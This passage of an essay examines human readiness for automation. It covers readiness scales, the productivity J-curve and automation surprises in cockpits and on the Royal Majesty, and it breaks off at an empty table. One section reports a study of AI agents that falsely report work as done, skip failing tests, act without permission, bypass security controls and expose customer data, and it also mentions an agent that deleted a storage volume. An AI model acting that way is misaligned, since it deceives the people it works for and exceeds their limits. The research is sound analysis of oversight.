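Ideally, both ratings rise together. In the early stages, the draft treats a human rating one level behind the technology as a moderate risk, two levels as high and three or more as very high. These thresholds become stricter as the technology approaches level 7, where engineers essentially freeze the design. The human rating can safely be a level or two ahead early on, because designers can test mock-up screens before any working software exists.

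### An autonomous ferry on both scales

*Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation* (Johnsen and Aminoff, 2024) applied the scale retrospectively to an autonomous passenger ferry that operators would monitor from a control room on shore. The technology was at TRL 4–5, but the project had only partly met levels 1 and 2 on the human scale.

If the preparation of people had kept pace with the technology, people resembling the future operators would already have been trying out prototypes. Instead, the team had to go back and describe how an operator's role changes when the ferry steers itself, write guidelines for alarms and for the information an operator on shore needs, and choose measures of operator performance. Under the draft standard's rule, a gap this wide would be a very high risk, though Johnsen and Aminoff refer only to potential project risks.

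Some of the gap arose because the project had done extensive work on human factors but had not documented it systematically or matched it to the levels. The assessors could reuse much of that material. A low HRL can therefore mean that the work wasn't done or that it wasn't properly documented. Undocumented work may still have improved the ferry, but it won't help a new control-room manager who never met the people who did it.

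### Adoption of the standard

The US Department of Defense announced on 1 August 2025 that it had adopted the standard. Congress had prompted the adoption by directing the department, in that year's defence act, to review the standard and report the HRL of every major development and acquisition programme (HFES, *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs*, 2025). The journalist Marjorie Censer reported from a 2026 aerospace conference that Judi See, who led the committee that wrote the standard, expects contractors to follow because the department will put HRLs in their contracts. See has an obvious interest in the scale's success, and the adoption is too recent to show whether programmes that report HRLs have fewer accidents.

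Yalim and Handley adapt the scale to AI by requiring both technical and social evidence at every level. Their example is a machine learning model that ranks maintenance jobs by urgency, a task on which engineers and managers disagree because they read the failure records differently. At level 1, the developers identify the records the model needs and study how staff interpret them. At level 4, they train the model until it meets its performance targets, and maintenance staff try part of the task with an early prototype. A very accurate model therefore stays at level 3 if maintenance staff haven't tried it. The example illustrates the method but doesn't test whether it prevents failures. HFES's *Proposed Standard* (August 2025) announced plans for a separate standard on testing AI with its actual users in realistic conditions.

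### Why preparation falls behind

A scale can reveal the gap, but the causes lie mostly in how organisations test, budget and compete.

Tests often leave out the people who will use the system, because colleagues are easier to recruit. HFES accepts students, colleagues and even members of the design team as test users up to level 4, and asks for more representative users from level 5 at the latest. A designer already knows what each button does and can operate a screen that a new user could not. Testing only in ordinary conditions also makes a design look better than it is, which is why tests at level 6 must include emergencies. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX would not have met this requirement, because they left out the alarms that a real sensor fault would set off.

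Problems found late are expensive to fix. HFES cites estimates from the 1990s that a project has committed about 70% of a system's lifetime costs by the detailed design phase, and that changes to a finished design can cost 60 to 100 times as much. These figures are old and the multiple surely varies, but once the design is final, organisations have a clear incentive to add a page to the manual or an hour to the training course, because either is cheaper than changing the machine.

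Manuals and training also take time, and much of that work has to wait for the design. In another of HFES's examples, a helmet display for pilots, the team drafts procedures at level 4 by borrowing from older cockpit displays. It revises them at level 5, finishes them at level 6 and tests them in the aircraft at level 7. No team can finish the instructions for a display whose symbols are still changing. If the engineers finish late and the launch date doesn't move, less time is left for training.

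The timing of costs and benefits makes this worse. An office that installs claims software on Monday may see faster payments by Friday, while the harm from skipping preparation might not appear until the first big storm. Training costs money immediately, and when it works, the result is often only that problems are avoided. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company's "2x" mandate for its software developers, cites earlier research on a "productivity pressure paradox", in which managers raise expectations without giving staff time to build skill, which undermines the gains they wanted. As the study notes, most of that research is qualitative or comes from other fields.

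The buyer of a system often doesn't bear its later costs. HFES puts training, operation and maintenance at 35% to 70% of a system's total cost, and a development team can save money by leaving difficulties for whoever pays for those stages. The work can also fall on people outside the organisation. Robodebt passed the work of checking earnings to welfare recipients, and no government budget recorded the hours they spent.

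Competition discourages even a careful organisation from waiting. If one insurer starts paying claims within hours, a rival that spends six months training its staff may lose customers. Both might prefer a market in which all insurers train their staff first, but neither gains by being the only one to do so. A requirement in every contract, of the kind See expects, would remove that disadvantage.

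AI developers compete publicly under similar pressure. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes how Meta's chief AI officer mocked Google after a new Meta model overtook all of Google's models on a widely watched ranking. Competition makes early release more tempting, but not inevitable. Google's flagship model, which its chief executive had promised for June, had still not appeared in September.

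### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that to benefit from a general purpose technology, a firm has to redesign its processes, train its workers and give its managers time to learn. General purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, spread through the whole economy and keep improving. Factories took about a generation to profit fully from electricity because owners had to rethink the layout of the building. Investments in redesign, training and learning are intangible, and national statistics mostly leave them out.

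The error arises from the way economists calculate productivity. They start from this equation:

growth in output = (capital's share × growth in capital) + (labour's share × growth in labour) + growth in productivity

Economists estimate productivity growth as the part of output growth that measured inputs don't explain. Suppose ten clerks settle 2,000 claims a month, or 200 each. Two of them then spend six months writing procedures for a new system and training the others, so the office settles only 1,600 claims a month. Measured output per clerk falls to 160. But the office has also produced procedures and skills, and if these are worth as much as the missing 400 claims a month, its productivity hasn't fallen.

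Later the ten clerks settle 2,600 claims a month with the system, and the error reverses. The procedures and skills are now capital that helps produce the output, but they are missing from the accounts. The calculation therefore counts their contribution as productivity growth, which makes that growth look higher than it is. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, like a J. It disappears once investment settles into a steady pattern, even though the firm still has to train people.

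Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If investors value a firm well above the price of its computers and buildings, part of the difference may be the training and processes that make the computers useful. In the published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), they calculated that US productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if the intangibles tied to computer hardware and software were counted. The estimate is less precise than that figure suggests, because the method relies on share prices being about right, and investors also pay for market power and sometimes overvalue firms.

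In this model the early dip is mostly measurement error, but later research found real losses as well. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Plants that adopted industrial AI lost productivity at first and gained later. Half-finished goods piled up, and the plants bought robots and shed workers, which suggests that the change disrupted production itself. Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average, but that average is a poor guide for a firm that might not get through them. The data predate today's AI agents.

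*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found a similar pattern in profit margins outside the technology sector, with thinner margins at firms in the early stages of adoption and better margins at mature adopters. This is a correlation, and the study suggests that the firms with most to gain may simply have adopted AI more aggressively. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that the software development industry is now at the bottom of the J, because firms have bought AI tools while their methods of specifying and checking the work lag behind.

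The J-curve explains why preparation looks like waste in the accounts, and so why a manager under pressure would cut it. It is a weaker guide to safety. Learning to use a system well eventually raises output, but practising what to do when it fails adds nothing in an ordinary month, so a firm could reach the profitable part of the curve without ever rehearsing a failure.

### Frequent model releases

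Preparation is worth more than the accounts show at first, but with AI it can also go out of date. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That is roughly one every 16 days. At that rate, an office that needs ten weeks to test a model, write procedures and train its clerks would see four more released before it had finished preparing for the first.

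The count somewhat overstates the burden. Google offers Carbon for the hardest projects, Hydrogen for quick everyday work and Neon for tasks in between, so few customers need all three. But Neon replaced Argon, which Google had introduced only on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Price changes also give customers a reason to switch. Carbon's introductory discount was due to end on 30 November, raising its input price from $2 to $4 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), while Neon cost $3.

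Neon took about 21 minutes per task, compared with 36 for Carbon. A clerk who checks each result as it arrives would therefore have 15 minutes less for each one, even though nobody had decided to cut her checking time. An office might reasonably conclude that little had changed if it looked only at Artificial Analysis' overall index, where Neon scored just one point more than Carbon.

The controls can also mislead users. Neon has four effort settings, from low to extra-high. On a visual reasoning test called GDP.pdf, it scored 33.4% at the high setting and 28.0% at extra-high. A rule to use the top setting for difficult documents may seem sensible, but it could make the results worse. Even a rule that works may not last, because Google refines these levels with every new model, according to *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

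Some preparation stays useful longer than the rest. A limit on what the system may pay and a clerk's ability to settle a claim by hand remain useful whichever model is running. Knowledge of which invoices the system misreads and the test results that justified the launch may be out of date the day the model changes. An office with little time would do well to start with the preparation that lasts and set aside money to repeat the rest.

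Frequent releases also make the readiness scales harder to apply, because the engineering design is supposed to be more or less settled by level 7. A supplier can replace the model inside a claims system that has been at level 9 for a year. The human rating should arguably then drop to 7 or lower until clerks have worked with the new model, but an office that updates its software automatically may not notice that a new rating is needed. Yalim and Handley list systems that keep learning as one of the unsolved problems in applying HRLs to AI.

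### The cost of waiting

Organisations can also be too slow to delegate. Elaine Herzberg might have survived if Uber had left Volvo's automatic braking switched on, and Anthropic found that users allow its agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. The harm from leaving a capable system unused is harder to see than the harm from a system that fails. For example, a three-week wait for a payment that software could have made in an hour is unlikely to prompt an inquiry.

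*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of about 28,500 US manufacturing plants in a compulsory Census Bureau survey used any AI in 2021. Plants with newer digital infrastructure and more structured management were more likely to use it. Some plants that didn't use AI may have been right to wait, because they lacked the groundwork or had no good use for it. The survey can't distinguish them from plants that were merely too cautious.

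Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much harm errors would do. Suppose a claims system would save €10 on each of 2,000 claims a month. Preparing for three more months would forgo €60,000. If the extra preparation prevented 15 wrong decisions a month at €200 each, it would save €3,000 a month and take 20 months to pay for itself. By then the office would probably have changed the model several times. For small claims with cheap, correctable mistakes, the office should probably start sooner and learn as it goes. The calculation would be very different if an error could kill somebody, or if a single flaw could affect every claim before anyone noticed.

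The new standard has gone furthest in defence, where complaints about delay are also loudest. AFCEA's *FY26 NDAA Text Outlines Acquisition Reform* quotes a report by the House Armed Services Committee that calls the US system for buying weapons "too slow, rigid and bureaucratic". Another nine-level scale could easily slow it further. But *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the US government's auditors, GAO, finds that the US defence department still struggles to deliver technology quickly, and suggests that requiring mature technology could make delivery faster. GAO's reasoning is about technology, but it may also apply to people, since a team that discovers at level 8 that soldiers can't operate its weapon has to redesign it.

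Much of the delay comes from doing the technical work first and the human work afterwards. HFES wants the two to proceed in parallel, so that most of the preparation is complete when the device is. An insurer buying a finished AI model can't prepare during the model's development, but it can still decide on payment limits and choose an owner while it negotiates the contract. It can also let the system settle the smallest claims first while clerks prepare for the larger ones.

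## Why do automated systems surprise the people in charge of them?

Even trained and experienced operators misjudge what their systems are doing. An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do what the operator expected. Much of the early research concerned airliners with "glass cockpits", where computer screens replaced many of the dials and a flight management system could fly a programmed route almost from takeoff to landing. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, list questions that pilots of these aircraft kept asking, such as what the automation was doing, what it would do next and how they had got into the current mode.

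### How the gap opens

The cause of a surprise usually occurs well before anyone notices a problem. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a Boeing 737 flight in which air traffic control told the pilots to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots did so but left the old cruising altitude in the flight computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have begun its descent, it stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. The pilots eventually worked out why and started the descent themselves. The computer then made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

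The crew believed they had programmed a descent, but the computer was working from an altitude they had forgotten to change. Woods, Sarter and their colleague Charles Billings called this kind of event an automation surprise, and they found the risk greatest when three conditions coincide: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its operators have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The Lion Air pilots on the 737 MAX faced all three, since they did not know MCAS existed.

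Crews usually notice the gap when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. By then they have missed the chance to correct the mistake while it was still harmless. At cruising height the delay may lead only to some lost speed and an awkward call from a controller, but near the ground it can leave too little time to recover.

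### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a state of a system that determines what an input does. For example, caps lock determines whether a key types a lowercase or a capital letter. A mode error is an action that suits one mode but is taken while the system is in another. If a user types a password without noticing that caps lock is on, the password is rejected.

The flight management system of the 737-300 offered at least five ways to change altitude, and it sometimes changed mode by itself. Airbus's A320 had similar features, and Sarter and Woods trace how they contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990:

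1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude the pilot had selected, and the automation changed by itself to a mode for levelling off.
2. The pilot, apparently unaware of this change, selected a lower altitude.
3. At other times he would also have had to pull a knob to start this kind of descent. During levelling off, selecting the lower altitude was enough, and the aircraft entered a mode called open descent.
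4. Open descent reduced the engines to idle and kept up speed by lowering the nose. It also ignored the altitude limits in the flight plan.
5. The crew noticed about ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway.

The pilot's belief at the second step is inferred from his actions. But the risk of error existed whatever he believed, because the effect of his input depended on a change that nobody in the cockpit had commanded. A person who switches on caps lock at least has a chance to notice pressing the key.

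Displays can have modes too. On one glass cockpit aircraft, pilots entered either a rate or an angle of descent in the same window. A rate of 2,500 feet a minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost the same there, though they are very different instructions.

### What pilots reported and what they could do

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Of those who had never flown another glass cockpit aircraft, 72% agreed that the automation still surprised them. Of those who had, 42% agreed, but there were only 19 pilots in this group. The largest group of problems concerned vertical navigation, the function that plans and flies climbs and descents. Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Pilots who had problems to report were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence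 of what surprises pilots than of how often they are surprised. In a later questionnaire, 145 Brazilian airline pilots reported an average of about two mode confusions a year, and they also found vertical navigation the most confusing.

The researchers also watched ten crews train to fly the 737-300. The crews soon learned the standard procedures, but in the last sessions many pilots still had trouble with unfamiliar situations. A pilot could describe how the automatic throttle behaves in a normal takeoff and then fail to apply that knowledge to an abandoned one.

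For a more demanding test, Sarter and Woods put 20 pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for an airline and six were finishing their training. Most handled the routine tasks without difficulty. Just before takeoff, the pilots had to say how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the engines and brake, but did not mention switching off the automatic throttle, which would push the throttles forward again below 64 knots. The other four included that step, though one of them thought it was standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

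The pilots also had to explain how they would leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams that guide it to the runway. Three pilots knew all three methods, and seven knew none. If a controller orders a pilot to turn away from another aircraft, the pilot has no time to try one button after another. Later the experimenters switched off the glideslope, the beam that guides the descent. Its indicator disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice.

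These results are stronger evidence about what pilots understand than about what they would do, because the pilots described the abandoned takeoff but did not fly it. Some later argued that they could have held the levers back by hand. Experience helped less than one might expect, with major differences between the two groups on only three tasks. One pilot remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can fly for years using a few familiar methods, so they may never meet a situation that would reveal what they have misunderstood.

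The same two researchers then studied the A320, whose automation had more authority than that of earlier aircraft. They collected surprises from its pilots and ran a simulation of complete flights. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also had more opportunities to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the system did more by itself and its parts were more closely linked. Pilots of a highly automated aircraft can get into trouble just by failing to act, whereas on simpler equipment they generally had to do something wrong.

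In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain surprises of this kind and received 178 usable replies. In one scenario, an aircraft turned too late and overshot the beam leading to the runway, which could also happen with a pilot flying by hand, and 83% gave sound explanations. Only 21% did so when an aircraft missed an altitude restriction on a programmed descent, where pilots cannot see the computer's calculations. In a third scenario, which resembled the Bangalore trap, a pilot selected a lower altitude just as the aircraft began to level off, and 49% could explain what followed. Neither flight hours nor experience with automation predicted who would do well. A pilot who cannot explain a situation on paper may still be able to handle it, but will find it hard to predict what the aircraft will do in a slightly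 different one.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. The next evening, with 1,509 people on board, it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the voyage.

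The autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. Sometime after departure, the receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's speed and heading. Dead reckoning cannot detect a current that pushes a ship sideways. From then on, the autopilot kept the estimated position on the track while the ship itself drifted off it.

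The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm. It then showed "SOL", for an invalid satellite solution, and "DR", for dead reckoning, on a screen about nine centimetres wide. All the watch officers knew what these letters meant but testified that they had not seen them. The receiver could also have set off a louder external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

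Like the officers, the autopilot did not detect the problem. The receiver's data still identified it as a GPS source, and only a status field marked the positions as invalid. The autopilot kept steering by them. Its manufacturer told investigators that, during the ship's construction, it had learned that a Loran-C receiver would back up the GPS, with no mention of dead reckoning. Loran-C calculates a position from radio stations on land, so it would have revealed the drift.

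The officers' usual check was circular because the GPS position they marked on a chart every hour and the radar map that showed the ship on its track both relied on the same wrong position. The Loran-C receiver on the bridge gave an independent position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to reconcile with the error of at least 15 miles that the master discovered after the grounding, since dead reckoning errors usually build up gradually.

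Other evidence was available outside the bridge equipment. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target roughly where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare on the water kept him from identifying it, but he told the master that the ship had passed the buoy. He did not mention the glare to the master or to the second officer, who took over at 20:00. Soon after 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red ones. The red lights probably belonged to radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes cannot normally see. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

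At about 21:45 the master asked the second officer whether he had seen the next buoy. He had not, but he said yes because the GPS showed the ship on course. After 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead, and again the second officer took no action. He switched to manual steering only at about 22:20, when the ship suddenly swerved, and it grounded five minutes later. As in the cockpit studies, the operators noticed the problem from the vehicle's behaviour rather than from its displays.

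The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. A false report to the master is misconduct however good the ship's displays are, but the second officer apparently thought he was skipping a formality, because the equipment had given him so little reason to doubt the position. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite conflicting evidence, probably made the lights easier to dismiss.

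### When AI agents surprise their users

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user had not expected, and excluded cases in which the agent was simply unable to do the task, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They used a language model to classify the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. They divided the failures into 23 categories and seven groups.

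| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | It departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports work it never did |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | It takes a consequential action without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | It gives in to the user against the evidence |
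| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names and bookings |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It skips failing tests so that they seem to pass |

The shares show what people complain about, not how often agents fail. Users post about failures that annoy or alarm them, and nobody counts the tasks that went well without a post. The larger communities were mostly about coding. The classifier missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

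A second part of the study shows that the Reddit counts would be misleading as a measure of prevalence. The researchers gave 73 experienced users written scenarios of failures and asked whether they had experienced them. Excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit, but 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. Across all 23 categories, the Reddit ranking had almost no correlation with what participants had experienced. Unprompted recall was no better a guide. When the researchers first asked participants to describe a failure from memory, only about half described a specific one, and nobody mentioned flattery.

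The survey doesn't measure how often failures happen either. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, most of them software engineers or researchers, and someone who has encountered a failure once counts the same as someone who encounters it every day.

The participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally expected the more serious categories to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Failures rated both serious and hard to notice included acting without permission, falsely reporting work as done, and bypassing a security control, which had the highest severity rating at 4.2 out of 5. An agent wrongly denying that it has a tool is only a nuisance, and its user can see the failure at once.

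Part of this relationship may come from who did the rating. Participants who had experienced a failure considered it less serious and easier to notice than those who were only imagining it. Only five of 17 raters had seen an agent bypass a security control, and only one of 14 had seen one expose information, so most of the ratings in the most alarming categories came from people imagining the failure. The bias could also run the other way, because people can only report a failure they eventually noticed, and some of those who said they had never met one may have missed it. Either way, a company should not take a lack of complaints as evidence that its agents stay within their limits.

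### Fixed rules and vague instructions

A cockpit mode follows rules that engineers wrote, and a pilot can learn them. A pilot who has been through the altitude trap once can avoid it afterwards, and an airline can warn every other pilot with one bulletin. Mauro and colleagues show that practice falls far short of this, but their questions at least had correct answers that a training course could teach.

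An agent has much more room to interpret its instructions, because a user who tells it to fix a piece of code has not said how. The user can therefore be wrong about how the agent will interpret the request, as well as about the state of the machine. The agent at PocketOS, for instance, responded to a problem with credentials by deleting a storage volume. A user who learns from one such surprise may still not be able to predict what the agent will do when the request is worded differently or the supplier has replaced the model.

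Mittal and colleagues cite a user who wanted an agent only to advise on a document, but the agent began rewriting the text. This resembles a mode error, since the user thought the agent was in an advisory role. However, that role may have existed only in the wording of the request, whereas a cockpit mode is built into the machinery. The user could have enforced the role by giving the agent a read-only copy of the document.

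A user can ask an agent in plain language what it is about to do, which is an advantage over a flight computer of the 1990s, but the answer may be wrong. False accounts of what the agent had done made up 10.3% of the failures on Reddit. In another 11.5%, the agent departed from the expected course, often a plan it had agreed with the user.

### Would more feedback help?

The obvious remedy is to show operators what the system is doing and what it will do next. The main objection is that they already have too much to watch. The best argument for this objection is Woods and Sarter's own escalation principle. As a situation gets worse, people have more to monitor, work out and tell one another, so any extra work the system demands tends to arrive when they are least able to take it on.

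The ship and the simulator both support this objection. A screen on the bridge showed the letters "DR" throughout the period of dead reckoning, and the glideslope indicator disappeared while the pilots were looking straight at it. Another label on either screen would probably have helped little. Sarter and Woods suggest signalling mode changes by sound or touch, because a pilot's eyes are already busy. They also suggest showing the system's recent and predicted behaviour in a single picture.

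Some feedback reduces the operator's work. Both receivers on the *Royal Majesty* sent positions to the autopilot, which used only one position at a time. By the navigator's account, the two should have agreed to within a mile near Bermuda and about 500 metres near the American coast. An alarm set to sound when they differed by three miles would have been silent on most voyages and would probably have sounded hours before the grounding. It would have needed no new sensor, and it would have compared the positions for the officers, who mostly were not doing so themselves.

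The other remedies also have drawbacks. Fewer modes would leave less to misunderstand, but airlines ask for the options. A system could block actions that look wrong, but without reliable information about what the pilot intended, it would interrupt constantly. Requiring the whole crew to agree to every input would give people back much of the work that the automation was supposed to take over.

Training can help where the rules are fixed. Mauro and colleagues want pilots to learn what each mode controls, which data it uses, what target it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. The last two would have covered the Bangalore trap. An insurer could ask the supplier of its claims system the same questions. The answers would probably be clear about payment limits but vaguer about how the model judges a blurred invoice.

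Agents usually report back with a log of every action, and Mittal and colleagues argue that such logs are too cumbersome to give people real oversight. They recommend a rehearsal before consequential tasks, progress reports arranged by goal while the agent works, and evidence such as screenshots afterwards. The study did not test these proposals. Its participants more often changed their instructions, which made up 36% of their longer-term remedies, although ignored instructions accounted for 13% of the failures on Reddit. One participant had learned to check the record of changed files instead of trusting the agent's summary. This catches a false report, but only after the agent has acted, which is too late to stop an email or a payment.

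Agents can also ask too often. Participants rated unnecessary requests for permission among the least serious failures, so users might accept more questions than they get now. But the participants were judging a short scenario, and someone who answers a hundred requests a day may feel differently. In the claims office, a clerk could not read a full log for each of 2,000 claims a month, but she could read one line per claim that gives the amount, when the system will pay it and anything unusual about how it reached its decision. The system would have to list the unusual claims first and delay each payment long enough for her to stop it.

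## Why do people who only monitor lose the ability to take over?

A clerk who stops a doubtful payment must then settle the claim herself, though she may not have settled one by hand for a year. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation tends to put people in this position. The paper dealt mainly with industrial plants where operators watched automatic controls run the process. Designers who considered operators unreliable tried to eliminate them, but still left them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including taking over when the automation failed.

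### Bainbridge's argument

Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an operator who has only monitored for years may handle the controls like a beginner. Experienced operators bring a plant smoothly to a new level of output with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make the output swing around the target. If the output starts to swing after the operator takes over, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged a correction. He also needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong by the time he takes over.

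Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve it less easily when they seldom use it. They also develop it only by using it and getting feedback on what worked, so a classroom course is a weak substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A claims office could likewise rely on its experienced clerks for years and notice the problem only when the last one who remembers the old procedure retires.

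Even an operator with perfect skill and memory needs to know the current state of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has had nothing to do for hours and must then act within seconds has very little information to go on. Researchers now say that such an operator lacks situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

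People cannot sustain the constant watching that would keep an operator up to date. Bainbridge cites 1950 research by Mackworth showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to spot rare faults, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, marked a wrong position on their chart every hour.

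The half-hour limit was found with displays on which little happens, so it doesn't apply directly to a clerk who reviews one claim after another and always has something to look at. But if 99 of every 100 claims are correct, mistakes are still rare, and it would be optimistic to assume that her attention holds up all day.

### Checking a better decision-maker

Bainbridge argues that even a fully alert person can't check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly if it was installed because it decides faster, considers more factors and applies more exact criteria than people do. The person can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to evaluate them.

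This argument works best where checking a decision means making it again. Some results are much easier to check than to produce, and a person may have information that the machine lacks, as the lookouts on the *Royal Majesty* did when they saw the red lights. An office can also check a sample of decisions afterwards, without time pressure. If a person must follow each decision as it happens, Bainbridge suggests making the computer use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if these are less efficient, though a company that bought the system for its speed is unlikely to want that.

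She also suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training. Operators who handle frequent alarms get practice as part of their normal work, which they don't get in a plant that almost never needs them. In a claims office with ten clerks and 2,000 claims a month, a system that passes on 10% of claims gives each clerk 20 a month to settle. If an improved version passes on 1%, each clerk gets two, and they will probably be difficult ones. The office then needs to spend more on training, even though its manager could cite the lower rate as evidence that training is unnecessary.

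### Doctors who had used AI

Bainbridge reasoned from psychology and experience in industry. Much of the recent evidence on what happens to experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years' experience.

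The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex, but adjustment cannot account for unrecorded differences. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. A change in patients or workload could explain this, but so could a large enough loss of skill. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

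Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues make this point when they argue that the doctors' skills were unlikely to have changed for unrelated reasons. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would be a change in attention, which might recover much faster than a lost skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after giving it up. The study measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9%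 to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. That final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after people stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The Norwegian study could have missed a small decline, particularly among the less experienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

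There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, but three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, though they studied only six. The Polish figures justify measuring unaided performance wherever AI becomes routine, but they don't establish that experts generally lose their skill.

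### People who learn with AI

Bainbridge worried that later generations might never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution, but this group was not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

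Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
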